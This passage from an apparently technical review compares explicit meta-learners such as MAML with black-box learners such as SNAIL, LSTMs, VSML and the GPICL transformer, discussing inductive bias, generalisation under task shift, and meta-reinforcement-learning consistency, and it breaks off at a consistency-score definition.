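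Ridge regression would solve all of these linear tasks, given enough examples. When the tasks change but remain linear, the hand-written procedure holds up better than the learned one, which is the opposite of what Woerner and colleagues propose.

### The limits of a toy problem

Much of this success comes from the design of the problem. Every task is linear, and the transformer is compared with ridge regression, which assumes linearity and is given the right noise level. Ridge regression therefore has no approximation error in the error equation. This comparison can show how many tasks an implicit learner needs to catch up with a correct assumption, but not how often the assumptions behind real explicit methods are wrong or how much accuracy is lost when they are.

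The tasks were also unusually easy to count. Raventós and colleagues note that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure their diversity, so their threshold can't be carried over to language models. The training and test inputs came from the same distribution, whereas moving from photographs to medical scans changes both the inputs and the task. Goddard and colleagues cite earlier work in which transformers failed when the input distribution changed.

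None of these researchers trained an explicit meta-learner alongside the transformer. Unlike MAML, ridge regression learns nothing from the training tasks, so it can't acquire a bias from them that later proves wrong.

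## Gradient descent against recurrent networks on sine curves and handwritten characters

Finn and Levine (2017), in *Meta-Learning and Universality*, compared MAML, an explicit meta-learner with a hand-written learning procedure, with two implicit, black-box learners. They trained all three on the same tasks and then tested them on tasks outside the training range. The three did about equally well on familiar tasks, but MAML did better on unfamiliar ones. This is nearly the reverse of what Woerner and colleagues claim about task shift.

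Finn and Levine also proved a theorem about which procedures MAML can represent, and it rules out one explanation of the experimental results.

### What one gradient step can represent

A large enough black-box learner can approximate any function of the support set and the query. Finn and Levine proved that MAML can match this with a deep enough network, even though the support set affects its predictions only through the gradient. For any continuous function of the support set and the query that does not depend on the order of the examples, there are starting weights from which a single gradient step brings the network arbitrarily close to that function over a bounded range of inputs.

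The proof builds such a network. Suppose first that the support set has one example, with input x and label y, and that the query is x*. A gradient step on one example changes each weight matrix in a very limited way. The change is the product of two vectors, the layer's input and the error signal that comes back to the layer, so it can respond to only one direction in the input. But a stack of N matrices multiplied together can change in N such ways at once. Finn and Levine therefore put a stack of N linear layers between a network that extracts features and a network that produces the output. They choose the weights so that information about the input travels forward and information about the label travels backward without mixing. After the gradient step, the stack turns the query into

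z = −α Σᵢ Aᵢ e(y) kᵢ(x, x*)

Here α is the step size and e(y) is the error signal, which depends on the label. The starting weights determine the matrix Aᵢ and the number kᵢ, which comes from comparing the support input with the query.

The next step is to divide the range of inputs into small cells and assign one pair of cells to each layer. Let kᵢ be 1 if x lies in the first cell of the pair and x* in the second, and 0 otherwise, and let Aᵢ copy the label into slot i of z. Then z is a long list of zeros except for one slot, which contains y. The position of that slot gives x and x* to within the width of a cell. The output network can approximate any function of z, so it can approximate the target procedure's prediction.

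With several examples, the gradient is an average over them, so the list contains all of the examples but not their order. The theorem therefore covers only procedures that ignore order. If the labels are continuous numbers, the proof also requires that no two examples have the same input.

In this construction, the gradient step writes the examples into the weights, and the output network does nearly all the learning. The construction works even if the gradient points in the wrong direction. A MAML network could therefore, in principle, contain a black-box learner and use gradient descent only to pass it the data.

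### Conditions on depth and loss

The proof requires an extremely deep network. If we cut a one-dimensional input into 100 cells, there are 10,000 pairs of cells, so the network needs about 10,000 layers. Finn and Levine call the proof "simple though inefficient" and think a much more efficient one probably exists.

An experiment with cubic polynomials tested whether depth matters in practice. Each task supplied 40 points on one polynomial, which MAML had to fit in a single gradient step. The networks had one to five hidden layers and, apart from the shallowest, about 40,000 weights each. MAML did better with more layers. A comparison network that received the polynomial's coefficients as an input, and so had nothing to learn from examples, did no better with more than one hidden layer. Since one layer was enough to represent the polynomial, the extra depth evidently helped MAML learn it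 from examples.

The theorem also requires a loss whose gradient reveals the label. Suppose the network predicts 0 before the step. With squared error (halved, as is usual), the gradient is −y, so labels of 3 and 30 give −3 and −30. With absolute error, both labels give −1, so the gradient doesn't distinguish them. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, meets the condition, but hinge loss fails it for the same reason as absolute error.

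A deep enough MAML network can bring the approximation error in the error equation as close to zero as we like, at least among procedures that ignore order. Fixing gradient descent therefore affects which procedures are easy to find, not which ones MAML can represent. Finn and Levine expect a much simpler network to be enough when the gradient points towards improvement, as it normally does, and they describe this as a bias that recurrent meta-learners lack. Woerner and colleagues' phrase about assumptions on "the structure of optimal solutions" fits a prototype rule better than it fits MAML, because a prototype rule excludes some solutions.

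### Taller curves and slanted characters

For the first experiment, each task was a sine curve

y = A sin(x − p)

with amplitude A between 0.1 and 5 and phase p between 0 and π. The learner saw five points on the curve and had to predict others. After meta-training, Finn and Levine tested amplitudes from 5 to 10 and phases from π to 2π. The second experiment used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. The learners trained on five-way one-shot tasks, and the researchers then sheared (slanted) or rescaled the characters by varying amounts.

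The two methods compared with MAML were SNAIL ("simple neural attentive meta-learner") and MetaNet ("meta networks"). SNAIL reads the support examples as a sequence, with the query at the end. Its convolution layers combine each item with one a fixed distance earlier, and its attention layers let each item use information from everything before it. The version for sine curves had two blocks, each with four convolutions that reached 1, 2, 4 and 8 places back, followed by attention. In MetaNet, one network generates fast-changing weights for another. Finn and Levine call both methods recurrent, although SNAIL consists of convolutions and attention.

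The comparison was reasonably fair. On Omniglot, all three learners used the same four-layer image network, and the researchers ran each method using its inventors' code and default settings. On sine curves, they trained both MAML and SNAIL for 70,000 iterations and evaluated each on 1,200 trials. MAML used a network with two hidden layers of 100 units and took five gradient steps per task.

MAML performed better on the unfamiliar amplitudes and phases and on the distorted characters. Finn and Levine plotted these results without a table, so the direction of the difference is clearer than its size. They credit MAML's "strong inductive bias for reasonable learning strategies". Woerner and colleagues use almost the same phrase for what they consider a disadvantage.

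MAML also kept working with far more gradient steps than it was trained with. On sine curves, a network trained to adapt in five steps kept improving after the fifth, especially on curves outside the training range. Finn and colleagues had seen a similar improvement in the original MAML experiments. On 20-way one-shot Omniglot tasks, a network trained with five steps could take 100 without losing test accuracy. A network with random starting weights also learned the 20 support images perfectly, but it did very badly on new images of the same characters. So the learned starting weights protected MAML from overfitting, and the hand-written rule let it keep adapting after a single forward pass would have stopped.

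A simple case shows why this could help with taller curves. Suppose the predictor is a·sin x, with a single weight a that starts at 0, and the support set is one point at the peak, where sin x = 1. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.8, one gradient step gives a = 0.8y. A familiar amplitude of 4 gives an estimate of 3.2, and an unfamiliar amplitude of 8 gives 6.4. Each further step removes 80% of the remaining error, so after five steps the estimate for the amplitude of 8 is 7.997. A black-box learner that was never trained on an amplitude above 5 might instead give 5, much as the task-bound estimator gave 1 when the slope was 3.

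The shifts in the sine experiment suit gradient descent unusually well. Moving the phase by π turns a sine curve upside down:

A sin(x − p − π) = −A sin(x − p)

Every curve with a phase between π and 2π is therefore a training curve with the sign of its labels reversed, and every curve with an amplitude between 5 and 10 is a training curve stretched by at most a factor of two. If a linear output layer starts by predicting zero, multiplying all the labels by a constant multiplies its predictions after a gradient step on squared error by the same constant. MAML has this property only roughly, because it adjusts all its layers and needn't start from zero. Still, it starts with roughly the symmetry needed for the test curves, whereas SNAIL would have had to learn that symmetry from training curves that could be fitted without it.

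This explanation doesn't cover the slanted characters. Only the images change there, so the advantage can't come from a rule about scaling labels. The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of the gradient steps from that of the learned features.

### A learned optimiser that contains MAML

If gradient descent is only one of many possible learning rules, a system that can learn its own rule should do at least as well. Ravi and Larochelle had proposed such a system in 2017, the meta-learner LSTM. An LSTM is a recurrent network with a memory that it updates through "gates", which are numbers between 0 and 1. Here the memory holds the weights θ of a second network, the one that classifies the images, and the update is

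θ′ = f θ − i ∇L

The gate f determines how much of each old weight to keep, and the gate i acts as a step size. The method is a learned optimiser because the LSTM computes both gates separately for every weight, from that weight's current value, its gradient, the loss and the previous gate values.

If gate f is always 1 and gate i is always α, the formula is the one MAML uses. Huisman (2024), in *Understanding deep meta-learning*, used this to prove that the meta-learner LSTM contains MAML as a special case. The proof only requires that the gates ignore their inputs and have suitable constant terms. For a step size of 0.01, the constant term of gate i is −ln 99, or about −4.6. Unlike Finn and Levine's theorem, this result holds for a network of any depth.

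In practice, the more general method did worse. Huisman tested it on miniImageNet and on CUB, a collection of bird photographs, and then tested each learner on the dataset it had not been trained on. The table gives the median accuracy, in percent, over five runs on five-way tasks, with one-shot results before the slash and five-shot results after it.

| Learner | miniImageNet | CUB | Trained on miniImageNet, tested on CUB | Trained on CUB, tested on miniImageNet |
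|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta-learner LSTM | 45 / 61 | 50 / 65 | 34 / 52 | 29 / 37 |
| Meta-learner LSTM, improved | 48 / 63 | 53 / 71 | 37 / 55 | 32 / 43 |
| TURTLE, first-order | 43 / 59 | 50 / 64 | 36 / 54 | 30 / 31 |
| TURTLE | 48 / 62 | 53 / 72 | 38 / 56 | 30 / 44 |
| MAML, first-order | 46 / 63 | 52 / 72 | 34 / 54 | 31 / 45 |
| MAML | 47 / 63 | 52 / 73 | 35 / 56 | 31 / 47 |

Huisman suspected two causes. One was the LSTM's memory, which makes each update depend on earlier ones and so enlarges the space of rules to search. The other was that the meta-learner LSTM is a first-order method, meaning that it saves computation by leaving out second-order gradients, the gradients through gradients that MAML uses. Without them, meta-training does not account for how the learned optimiser's change to the weights at step 1 affects the gradient it receives at step 2.

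The same shortcut does little harm to MAML. Huisman, Plaat and van Rijn (2021) offer an explanation in *Stateless Neural Meta-Learning using Second-Order Gradients*. First-order MAML moves its starting weights in the direction that would improve the adapted network on the query set. If the loss is reasonably smooth, that direction leads towards good weights for the task, which are a sensible starting point. A learned optimiser, however, has to learn a strategy over several steps, and the shortcut removes the information about how one step affects the next.

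To test both suspicions, Huisman built TURTLE, which replaces the LSTM with a feed-forward network that has no memory and trains it with second-order gradients. TURTLE did better than MAML and the meta-learner LSTM on sine curves with five examples, and came within about a point of MAML on familiar photographs. Without second-order gradients, it lost three to eight points on those photographs. The improved meta-learner LSTM also used second-order gradients and nearly caught up with MAML, although it kept its memory. The missing gradients therefore look like the main cause. The improved LSTM is weaker evidence for this, because Huisman also changed the form of its inputs and the number of updates per task.

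### Bias or optimisation

The meta-learner LSTM can represent everything that MAML can, so its approximation error is no higher than MAML's. Its poor scores on familiar photographs must therefore come from estimation error, which a shortage of training tasks or a poor search could cause. A better search removed most of this error without new training data, so Huisman's result is mainly evidence about optimisation. It is also a practical reason to write gradient descent in by hand, since meta-training then doesn't have to discover it.

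In Finn and Levine's results, SNAIL and MetaNet matched MAML on familiar tasks, so meta-training had found good procedures for those tasks. The two models' lower scores on unfamiliar tasks therefore point to a difference in inductive bias.

Huisman's cross-dataset scores give only modest support for this bias. On five-shot miniImageNet tasks, training on birds instead of miniImageNet lowered accuracy by 16 points for MAML, 18 for TURTLE and 20 for the improved LSTM. On five-shot bird tasks, training on miniImageNet instead of birds lowered it by 17 points for MAML and 16 for each of the others. In one-shot bird tests after training on miniImageNet, both learned optimisers were slightly more accurate than MAML. Huisman's earlier thesis, *Revisiting Learned Optimizers in Few-Shot Settings* (2021), predicted that learned optimisers would learn faster than MAML under shift as well, but the results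 support this in only some of the comparisons.

*Are LSTMs Good Few-Shot Learners?* (Huisman, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) fed the support examples straight into a plain LSTM with no hand-written gradient step, which makes the LSTM a fully algorithm-implicit learner. After meta-training on 70,000 sine curves, the LSTM had a mean squared error of 0.010 with ten examples per curve, against 0.033 for MAML. With 20 examples, MAML was slightly better, at 0.005 against 0.007. On miniImageNet, the LSTM did no better than guessing, although it had more than 400 times as many parameters as MAML.

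Part of the difficulty was that an LSTM normally reads examples one after another, so their order can affect its predictions. On Omniglot, some runs of the ordinary LSTM never learned anything. Averaging the LSTM's states over the support set removed the effect of order and made training stable, but that alone wasn't enough for it to do well on photographs. Huisman and colleagues suspected the reason was that one network had to both represent images and learn from them.

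Their remedy, OP-LSTM (for "outer product"), separates the two. An ordinary network represents the image, and an LSTM determines how to change that network's weights. In the tests on photographs, it changes only the last layer's weights. For each support example, the LSTM receives the prediction and the correct label and outputs a signal. The method multiplies this signal by the layer's input and averages the results over the examples to get the weight change. If the signal is proportional to the error, the result is close to gradient descent, and if the signal is the label itself, the result is close to a prototype classifier. OP-LSTM receives no gradients on the support set, yet its updates grew closer to both of these hand-written rules during meta-training.

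OP-LSTM classified 67.9% of five-shot miniImageNet queries correctly, against 63.0% for MAML. It also beat MAML in all four cross-dataset tests, by between 3.2 and 4.9 points. Its lead over the best gradient-based method in each test was smaller, from 0.3 to 2.5 points. Huisman and colleagues tuned OP-LSTM themselves but took MAML's settings for images from earlier work, so they describe the comparison as illustrative. Still, the learned rule performed at least as well as gradient descent when the test photographs came from a different dataset. It had a good deal of built-in structure to help it, including the averaging and the form of the weight change.

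### From SNAIL to transformers

Vettoruzzo and colleagues cite Finn and Levine's experiments as evidence that black-box meta-learners acquire less general strategies than MAML does. The experiments provide only narrow support for this broad conclusion. They tested the learners on stretched curves and slanted letters, a much smaller change than moving from photographs to medical scans. The black-box learners were early designs, and Woerner and colleagues note that SNAIL can't handle a different number of classes or support set size. Training tasks were plentiful, so the experiments don't test the claim about scarce training tasks. The training tasks were also all alike, since two numbers describe any sine curve. A wider range of tasks might have helped the black-box learners, as it helped the transformers that Goddard and colleagues trained.

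Learned methods for controlling optimisation algorithms have shown a similar weakness. *Reinforcement learning to choose optimizers* (2026) cites tests by Ma and colleagues in which these methods failed on problems unlike their training problems, while classical algorithms remained robust.

Transformers complicate this comparison because they can learn to perform gradient descent. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* that one layer of linear attention can carry out exactly one gradient step on the examples in its input. When they trained such a layer on linear regression, it learned almost the same weights they had constructed by hand to perform that step. Models with several layers did better than the same number of plain gradient steps and behaved like an improved version of gradient descent. On Finn and colleagues' sine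 curves, a transformer with ordinary layers followed by linear attention matched a meta-learned network that adapts its output layer with one gradient step. The match was looser with standard attention.

*General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers* (2022) points out that MAML inherits the generalisation properties of gradient descent. A transformer that has learned gradient descent should inherit them too, and they include weaknesses. Von Oswald and colleagues tested their trained layer and real gradient descent on linear tasks with larger inputs than in training, and both got worse in the same way. The reason is the step size. In one dimension, a gradient step multiplies the error in the estimated slope by

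1 − αx²

With α = 0.8, an input of 1 makes this factor 0.2, so the error shrinks quickly, but an input of 2 makes it −2.2, so each step more than doubles the size of the error. The rule that worked for an amplitude of 8 in the earlier example fails here because its step size suited only the inputs it was tuned on.

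## A transformer that learns to learn from transformed digits

A computer can generate as many sine curves and linear functions as a meta-learner needs, but collections of labelled images are scarcer. In 2022 Louis Kirsch and three colleagues made millions of image tasks from a single collection and used them to train an ordinary transformer, which they called GPICL, for "general-purpose in-context learner". Their paper, *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, last revised in 2024, tests how well a learner with little built-in structure can learn if it has enough training tasks. It also compares GPICL with plain gradient descent, with MAML, and with VSML, an algorithm-implicit learner with a strong built-in symmetry.

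### One dataset, millions of tasks

The raw material is MNIST, a collection of small images of the handwritten digits 0 to 9. To make a task, a program draws a random matrix A and a random reordering ρ of the ten labels. It then transforms every image x and label y in the same way:

x′ = A x

y′ = ρ(y)

Each image is a list of 3,072 numbers (32 by 32 pixels in three colour channels), and the entries of the matrix A come from a normal distribution with variance 1/3,072. Every number in the new image is a random weighted sum of all the old pixels, so the digit looks like noise. The labels also change between tasks, so all the threes might have the label 7 in one task and 0 in the next. The ten labels alone allow 3,628,800 orderings.

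The transformation roughly preserves distances between images. On average, the squared distance between two images stays the same, and with 3,072 numbers it typically changes by less than 3%, so two similar threes remain similar. A learner can therefore classify a new image by comparing it with the labelled ones, even if its training did not include this matrix.

GPICL reads 100 examples of one task in sequence. Each position contains an image and the label of the image before it, and the transformer predicts the label of the current image. The training loss is

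J = average over tasks of Σⱼ loss(prediction of yⱼ, yⱼ)

where the prediction of yⱼ may use the image xⱼ and the j − 1 labelled examples that came before it. One sequence thus trains the transformer on every support set size from 0 to 99. To make the sum small, the transformer has to improve quickly as examples come in.

The weights stay fixed during meta-testing. The researchers gave GPICL a sequence of images it had not trained on, usually with a new matrix and a new label order, and recorded its predictions.

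### Memorising, recognising and learning

The researchers varied the number of tasks from one to about 17 million, measured how much accuracy rose from the first prediction in a sequence to the last, and found three phases.

When trained on few tasks, the transformer memorises all of them. It classifies even the first image of a training task correctly, before it has seen any labels, and further examples don't help. This is possible because a projected image contains some information about the matrix that produced it. With more tasks, the transformer needs some examples to recognise the training task. Much like the task-bound estimator in the regression experiments, it then becomes more accurate within the sequence, but only on training tasks. With even more tasks, its accuracy also rises on new ones, including tasks made from other collections, such as Fashion MNIST (pictures of clothing)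 and KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters).

The last phase required at least 8,192 tasks (2¹³) and a large enough transformer. A network that saw one image at a time, with no labelled examples, never reached it. The number of tasks this network could handle grew only in proportion to its size.

The researchers trained a small transformer from 32 random starts for each number of tasks. Close to the threshold, at around 6,000 tasks, the random start determined the outcome: some runs memorised and others generalised, with almost none in between. The threshold also depends on the training set-up. In another set of runs, the transformer was still memorising at 16,384 tasks, and heavier weight decay, which had lowered the threshold for regression, did not make it generalise.

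Once GPICL generalised, it performed well when the dataset changed. After meta-training on MNIST, it learned Fashion MNIST tasks as well as a transformer meta-trained on Fashion MNIST. When it was meta-trained on Fashion MNIST and tested on MNIST, it lost some accuracy.

### A plateau of 35,000 steps

Training can stall even when there are enough tasks. When the researchers trained GPICL on 65,536 tasks made from Fashion MNIST, the loss stayed near 2.3 for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. A loss of 2.3 (ln 10) is what a learner gets by giving all ten labels equal probability. The loss on new tasks rose a little during this plateau, because the transformer was memorising small accidental regularities in the training data.

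They found three remedies. One is to put more tasks into each training batch, which makes the gradients less noisy. The plateau then lasts fewer steps, although the transformer processes more tasks in total before leaving it.

Another way to shorten the plateau is to adjust the optimiser, Adam, which divides each weight's gradient by its recent typical size. Adam adds a small constant to the divisor to prevent division by zero. During the plateau, this constant was much larger than most gradients, and reducing it shortened the plateau by more than half.

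The third remedy is to keep the label order fixed in part of every batch. The transformer can memorise that order early, and the plateau disappears. It then learns the general procedure, even when a large part of the data has the fixed order.

Adding tasks made the plateau longer. After 50,000 steps, runs with few tasks had memorised them, runs with a moderate number had generalised, and runs with very many were still on the plateau unless they used large batches. An implicit learner may therefore need more training as well as more tasks.

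Kim, Kwon and colleagues (2024), in *Task Diversity Shortens the In-Context Learning Plateau*, found what looks like the opposite when they trained transformers on several families of functions at once. A transformer trained on linear regression alone took 35,600 steps to leave the plateau, but one trained on equal shares of linear regression and five other families left it on linear regression after 1,900. On a parity problem, in which the label depends on two hidden inputs out of ten, a transformer trained on that problem alone learned nothing in a million steps, while one trained on the mixture of six left the plateau after 2,300.

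Kim and colleagues also found that during the plateau, the transformer recognises the family but ignores the labelled examples, and gives the best prediction possible without them. All the families require the transformer to start using the examples, so progress on one can help with the others. GPICL's extra tasks are all variations on one problem and equally hard to start learning, which may be why they didn't help in this way. However, the mixture did not help with a task based on random automata (simple rule-following machines).

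### Scores after 99 examples

The researchers meta-trained GPICL and three other meta-learners on transformed MNIST, then gave each 99 labelled examples of a new task and had it label the hundredth image. Plain gradient descent started from random weights. The table shows accuracy in percent, and guessing would give about 10. CIFAR10 contains colour photographs of animals and vehicles.

| Learner | MNIST | Fashion MNIST | KMNIST | CIFAR10 |
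|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent | 70.3 | 50.8 | 37.9 | 14.8 |
| MAML | 53.7 | 48.4 | 36.3 | 17.4 |
| VSML | 79.0 | 68.5 | 54.7 | 24.1 |
| LSTM | 25.4 | 28.1 | 18.1 | 12.1 |
| GPICL | 73.7 | 62.2 | 53.4 | 19.4 |

These scores are several years old and come from small networks, with only four layers in GPICL's case. Each score also rests on only 768 predictions (three training runs, 16 tasks and 16 sequences per task), so chance alone would shift it by about one and a half points. GPICL's lead over gradient descent on MNIST and VSML's lead over GPICL on KMNIST may both be due to chance. VSML also leads GPICL on every other dataset, by larger margins.

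The test was hard for the two explicit methods because gradient descent usually goes through its data many times, but here it made only one update per example. MAML's result on MNIST is odd. It differed from plain gradient descent only in having learned starting weights, yet it scored 17 points lower. The researchers suggest that MAML mostly works by reusing features, which are of little use when every task scrambles the pixels. That could explain why the learned weights didn't help, but not why they lowered the score so much. MAML could have started from random weights too, so its meta-training probably worked poorly.

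The table also shows why a drop in accuracy is a poor measure of the harm done by task shift. Gradient descent scored 19.5 points lower on Fashion MNIST than on MNIST, even though it had no meta-training on MNIST, because Fashion MNIST is harder to learn from 99 examples. MAML's accuracy fell by only 5.3 points, but it was already low on MNIST. Both explicit methods were much less accurate than VSML and GPICL on the unfamiliar clothes and characters. That fits one reading of the claim by Woerner and colleagues, but the explicit methods were also less accurate on the familiar digits.

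### Why the two black boxes differed

GPICL and the LSTM are both black boxes, but their scores on MNIST differed by 48 points. The researchers attribute this gap to memory, meaning the numbers that a network can carry over from the examples to its next prediction. An in-context learner's weights contain only the general procedure, so everything it learns about the new task has to fit into this memory.

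An LSTM has a memory of fixed size. The one in the table had to summarise 99 images of 3,072 numbers each in 256 units. Doubling the units doubles the memory but roughly quadruples the number of weights. A transformer stores information about every example at every layer, so its memory grows with the support set.

To test the explanation, the researchers trained transformers, ordinary LSTMs, LSTMs with enlarged memories and a version of VSML without its symmetries, each in several sizes. Networks with equally large memories reached similar accuracy on new MNIST tasks, whatever their design, and memory size predicted accuracy better than the number of parameters did.

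Another test required little more than memory. Each task used ten random images with random labels, repeated throughout the sequence. GPICL, VSML and gradient descent scored 100%, MAML 99.8% and the LSTM 58.7%. The LSTM's low score may be partly due to training difficulties, since the researchers found larger LSTMs harder to optimise.

### A shared rule for every weight

VSML, short for "variable shared meta-learning", has a large memory and few parameters. Kirsch and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Meta Learning Backpropagation And Improving It*, built it by replacing every weight in an ordinary network with a tiny LSTM. In a network with one layer, there is an LSTM for each pair of a pixel a and a label b. Each has its own memory sₐᵦ, but they all follow the same learned rules f and g. In simplified form,

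sₐᵦ ← f(sₐᵦ, xₐ, eᵦ)

output for label b = Σₐ g(sₐᵦ)

Here xₐ is the pixel's value and eᵦ is the error in the last prediction for that label. Gradient descent fits the same pattern, since it changes the weight between pixel a and label b by −α xₐ eᵦ, and the output is again a sum over pixels. So the designers fixed which information reaches each weight, and meta-training determined how it is used there. VSML is algorithm-implicit, but much of the structure of a hand-written rule is built into it.

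The version that Kirsch and Schmidhuber tested had about 2,400 shared parameters and a memory of about 257,200 numbers. An ordinary recurrent network has many more weights than units of memory. Its weights can store many strategies that work only on its training tasks, while its memory leaves little room for learning anything new.

Sharing the rules also builds in a symmetry. Because the same rules apply to every pixel and every label, shuffling the pixels of all the images makes no systematic difference, and reordering the labels only reorders the outputs. The shared rules can't encode the fact that a particular pixel is usually dark in a 1. GPICL has to learn from thousands of scrambled tasks that such facts don't hold across tasks. The number of training tasks made little difference for VSML.

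VSML generalised even without scrambled tasks. After Kirsch and Schmidhuber meta-trained it on plain MNIST, it could learn Fashion MNIST, while an ordinary recurrent meta-learner overfitted badly. It also handled image sizes and numbers of classes that were not in its training. The rule it had learned was evidently different from gradient descent. When they showed it each digit twice, it usually got the digit right the second time with high confidence, whereas gradient descent was still making mistakes after 20 images.

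VSML runs an LSTM for every weight, which takes a lot of computation, and deeper versions are hard to train. Gradient descent on large batches of plentiful data also gave better final results than VSML.

As with Turnbull and Simon's fixed random features, a built-in bias reduced the need for training tasks without a hand-written learning procedure. VSML's symmetry is as appropriate for clothes and Japanese characters as for digits, and VSML had the best score on all of them, so the comparison doesn't support the idea that strong biases become a disadvantage on different tasks.

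### Bias in the data

Kirsch and colleagues describe GPICL as having minimal inductive bias. That describes the network fairly, but the random projections introduce an assumption. Suppose we treat the MNIST images as points in a 3,072-dimensional space and apply the same rotation to all of them before making the tasks. A random matrix combined with a fixed rotation has the same distribution as the random matrix alone, so the distribution of tasks doesn't change. The training data therefore contain no information about which pixels are neighbours. Shuffling the labels likewise removes any meaning from their names. Much the same assumption is built into VSML's network, whereas GPICL has to learn it from the data.

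VSML has its symmetry from the start, while GPICL has to learn it from thousands of tasks, after a long plateau, and only approximately. With too few projections, GPICL memorises the ones it has seen. But the assumption is easier to change when it is in the data, because a designer can weaken or replace it without inventing a new network.

Woerner and colleagues use a related trick in their own transformer, TAIL, which turns each image into a list of features and then scatters these features over random positions. They prove that reordering the features before they are scattered does not change the distribution of TAIL's predictions. The proof depends on the random scattering, not on what the transformer has learned, so the designers built in this symmetry too.

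Without the scattering, average accuracy on five-shot tasks fell from 99.2% to 98.8% for familiar kinds of images and from 87.6% to 83.1% for unfamiliar ones. This built-in assumption therefore helped much more on unfamiliar images, which is hard to reconcile with the designers' own warning about strong biases.

The choice of random transformation also matters. *Free Random Projection for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (Hayase, Collins and Inoue, 2025) replaced independent random rotations with products of a few basic ones. Two of these projections might be U₁U₂U₁ and U₁U₂U₂, which share their first two factors. The projections then form a tree, which the researchers hoped would suit tasks with branching futures. Agents trained with these projections generalised better across environments than agents with the same network trained with the standard kind. Hayase and colleagues therefore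 treat the distribution of projections as an inductive bias in its own right.

### The price of generality

Recognising photographs depends heavily on which pixels are neighbours, because edges, textures and shapes are patterns among nearby pixels. A learner that treats pixels as an unordered list lacks this information. GPICL scored 19.4% on CIFAR10, not far above guessing, and VSML was only a little better at 24.1%. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, GPICL scored 14.6%. Its training on digits helped little because the projections had hidden what digits look like.

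The researchers addressed this by adding outside knowledge of images. They passed every image through a network already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs, and applied the random projections to that network's features instead of to the pixels. They still meta-trained GPICL on MNIST alone. GPICL's accuracy on CIFAR10 after about 100 examples rose to about 45%, and it could still learn the other datasets.

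The improvement comes from a bias that the ImageNet network learned from photographs of similar things. The transformer compares examples in a general way, and the features determine which images count as similar. Such features help only if they suit the new task. Features from CLIP, a network trained on images with captions, sped up learning on many datasets but not on SVHN.

*Structured State Space Models for In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2023) later used the same random projections to create more training tasks for reinforcement learning agents and to let one network take inputs of different sizes. In *Automating AI Research* (2025), Kirsch describes a similar extension to simulated robots. *Meta-Learning Transformers to Improve In-Context Generalization* (2025) gets its variety from the data itself, training a transformer on many small datasets from different fields. Other researchers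 trained transformers on synthetic tables instead of real data.

GPICL's scores have also improved with better features and more varied training images. Woerner and colleagues retrained it on a large collection of image tasks, using features from a much stronger pretrained network. On CIFAR-FS, a benchmark of small photographs with five classes per task, its accuracy was 91.2% with five examples per class and 77.5% with one. A prototype rule using the same features, without meta-training, got 91.1% and 73.2%. Most of the accuracy therefore came from the features, and the learned procedure helped mainly when there was one example per class. On text and sound, the retrained GPICL did no better than chance.

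## Simulated robots and navigation outside the training tasks

In reinforcement learning, the learner collects its own data by acting, whereas in the experiments so far it was given its examples. The learner, or agent, observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number called a reward. It repeats this for a set number of steps, which make up an episode. Its rule for choosing actions is its policy, and training adjusts the policy to raise the return, which is the total reward in an episode.

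In meta-reinforcement learning, each task has its own rewards or physics. For example, a simulated robot may have to run at a different speed in each task and work out that speed from its rewards. The agent's support set is its own experience, so an agent with the wrong bias may collect the wrong data as well as draw the wrong conclusions from them.

Beck, Vuorio and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning*, arrange meta-learners by how much of the learning procedure the designer builds in, with MAML near one end and black-box networks near the other. In their example of a robot chef, a gradient-based robot may touch a hot stove several times before it has enough data for a useful update, while a black-box robot may need to touch it only once. But the black-box robot is unlikely to learn how to use a stove if it never encountered one in meta-training. On this view,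 built-in structure helps an agent with unfamiliar tasks but slows its learning on familiar ones, whereas Woerner and colleagues expect built-in structure to do harm on unfamiliar tasks.

### Two recurrent agents and a guarantee

For reinforcement learning, MAML runs a few episodes with its starting weights, estimates how each weight affects the return, and adjusts the weights to increase the return. RL² ("fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning") is a recurrent network. At each step it takes in the current state and its last action and reward, then updates its hidden state, which serves as its memory. The hidden state carries over between episodes of the same task. Its weights don't change after meta-training.

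VariBAD, short for "variational Bayes-adaptive deep reinforcement learning", separates identifying the task from acting. A recurrent network condenses the agent's experience into a probability distribution over a few numbers that describe the task. Meta-training adjusts this network so that another network can predict states and rewards from the distribution. The policy uses the distribution and the current state to choose actions. RL² and VariBAD are both algorithm-implicit, but VariBAD has more built-in structure.

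MAML has the consistency that Rajeswaran and colleagues describe, and the other two lack it. To define it exactly, let f(D, x) be a learner's answer to an input x after it has received data D from a task. The learner is consistent if, for every input x with right answer y,

f(D, x) → y as the amount of data in D grows without limit

In reinforcement learning, f is usually the policy and y is a best action. MAML is considered consistent because it can keep taking gradient steps as long as data arrive, which makes the starting weights matter less and less. RL² can only change its hidden state, and there is no guarantee that this state can represent an unfamiliar task or that the fixed weights would respond to it correctly. An agent trained only on goals to its left may treat all its experience as evidence about which of those goals it faces, much as the task-bound estimator kept returning 1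 even though every example indicated a slope of 3.

The consistency guarantee is limited. Xiong, Zintgraf and colleagues (2021) point out in *On the Practical Consistency of Meta-Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* that researchers call gradient descent consistent mainly because it works in practice, and that deep reinforcement learning usually isn't consistent in theory. Beck and colleagues note that a method like MAML converges only to a locally optimal policy, and that a single step along an estimated gradient can make the policy worse.

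### Training on one region and testing on another

Xiong and colleagues measured how much this property helps when data are plentiful but finite. In their simplest environment, an agent starts at the centre of a circle and has to find a goal on its edge. The reward at each step is minus the distance to the goal. They divided the edge into four regions (left, right, top and bottom), meta-trained agents on goals in one region and tested them on goals in another. A harder version gives no reward until the agent is close to the goal.

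The other environments use simulated bodies. The "half cheetah", a two-legged running robot, has to match a target speed. Xiong and colleagues split the speeds from −3 to 3 (negative speeds mean running backwards) into six ranges, and again trained on one range and tested on the others. They also moved agents from matching a speed to running as far as possible in a given direction, and between the cheetah's body and that of a four-legged "ant".

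To compare learners, they defined a consistency score:

score = (R_adapted − R_untrained) / (R_scratch − R_untrained)

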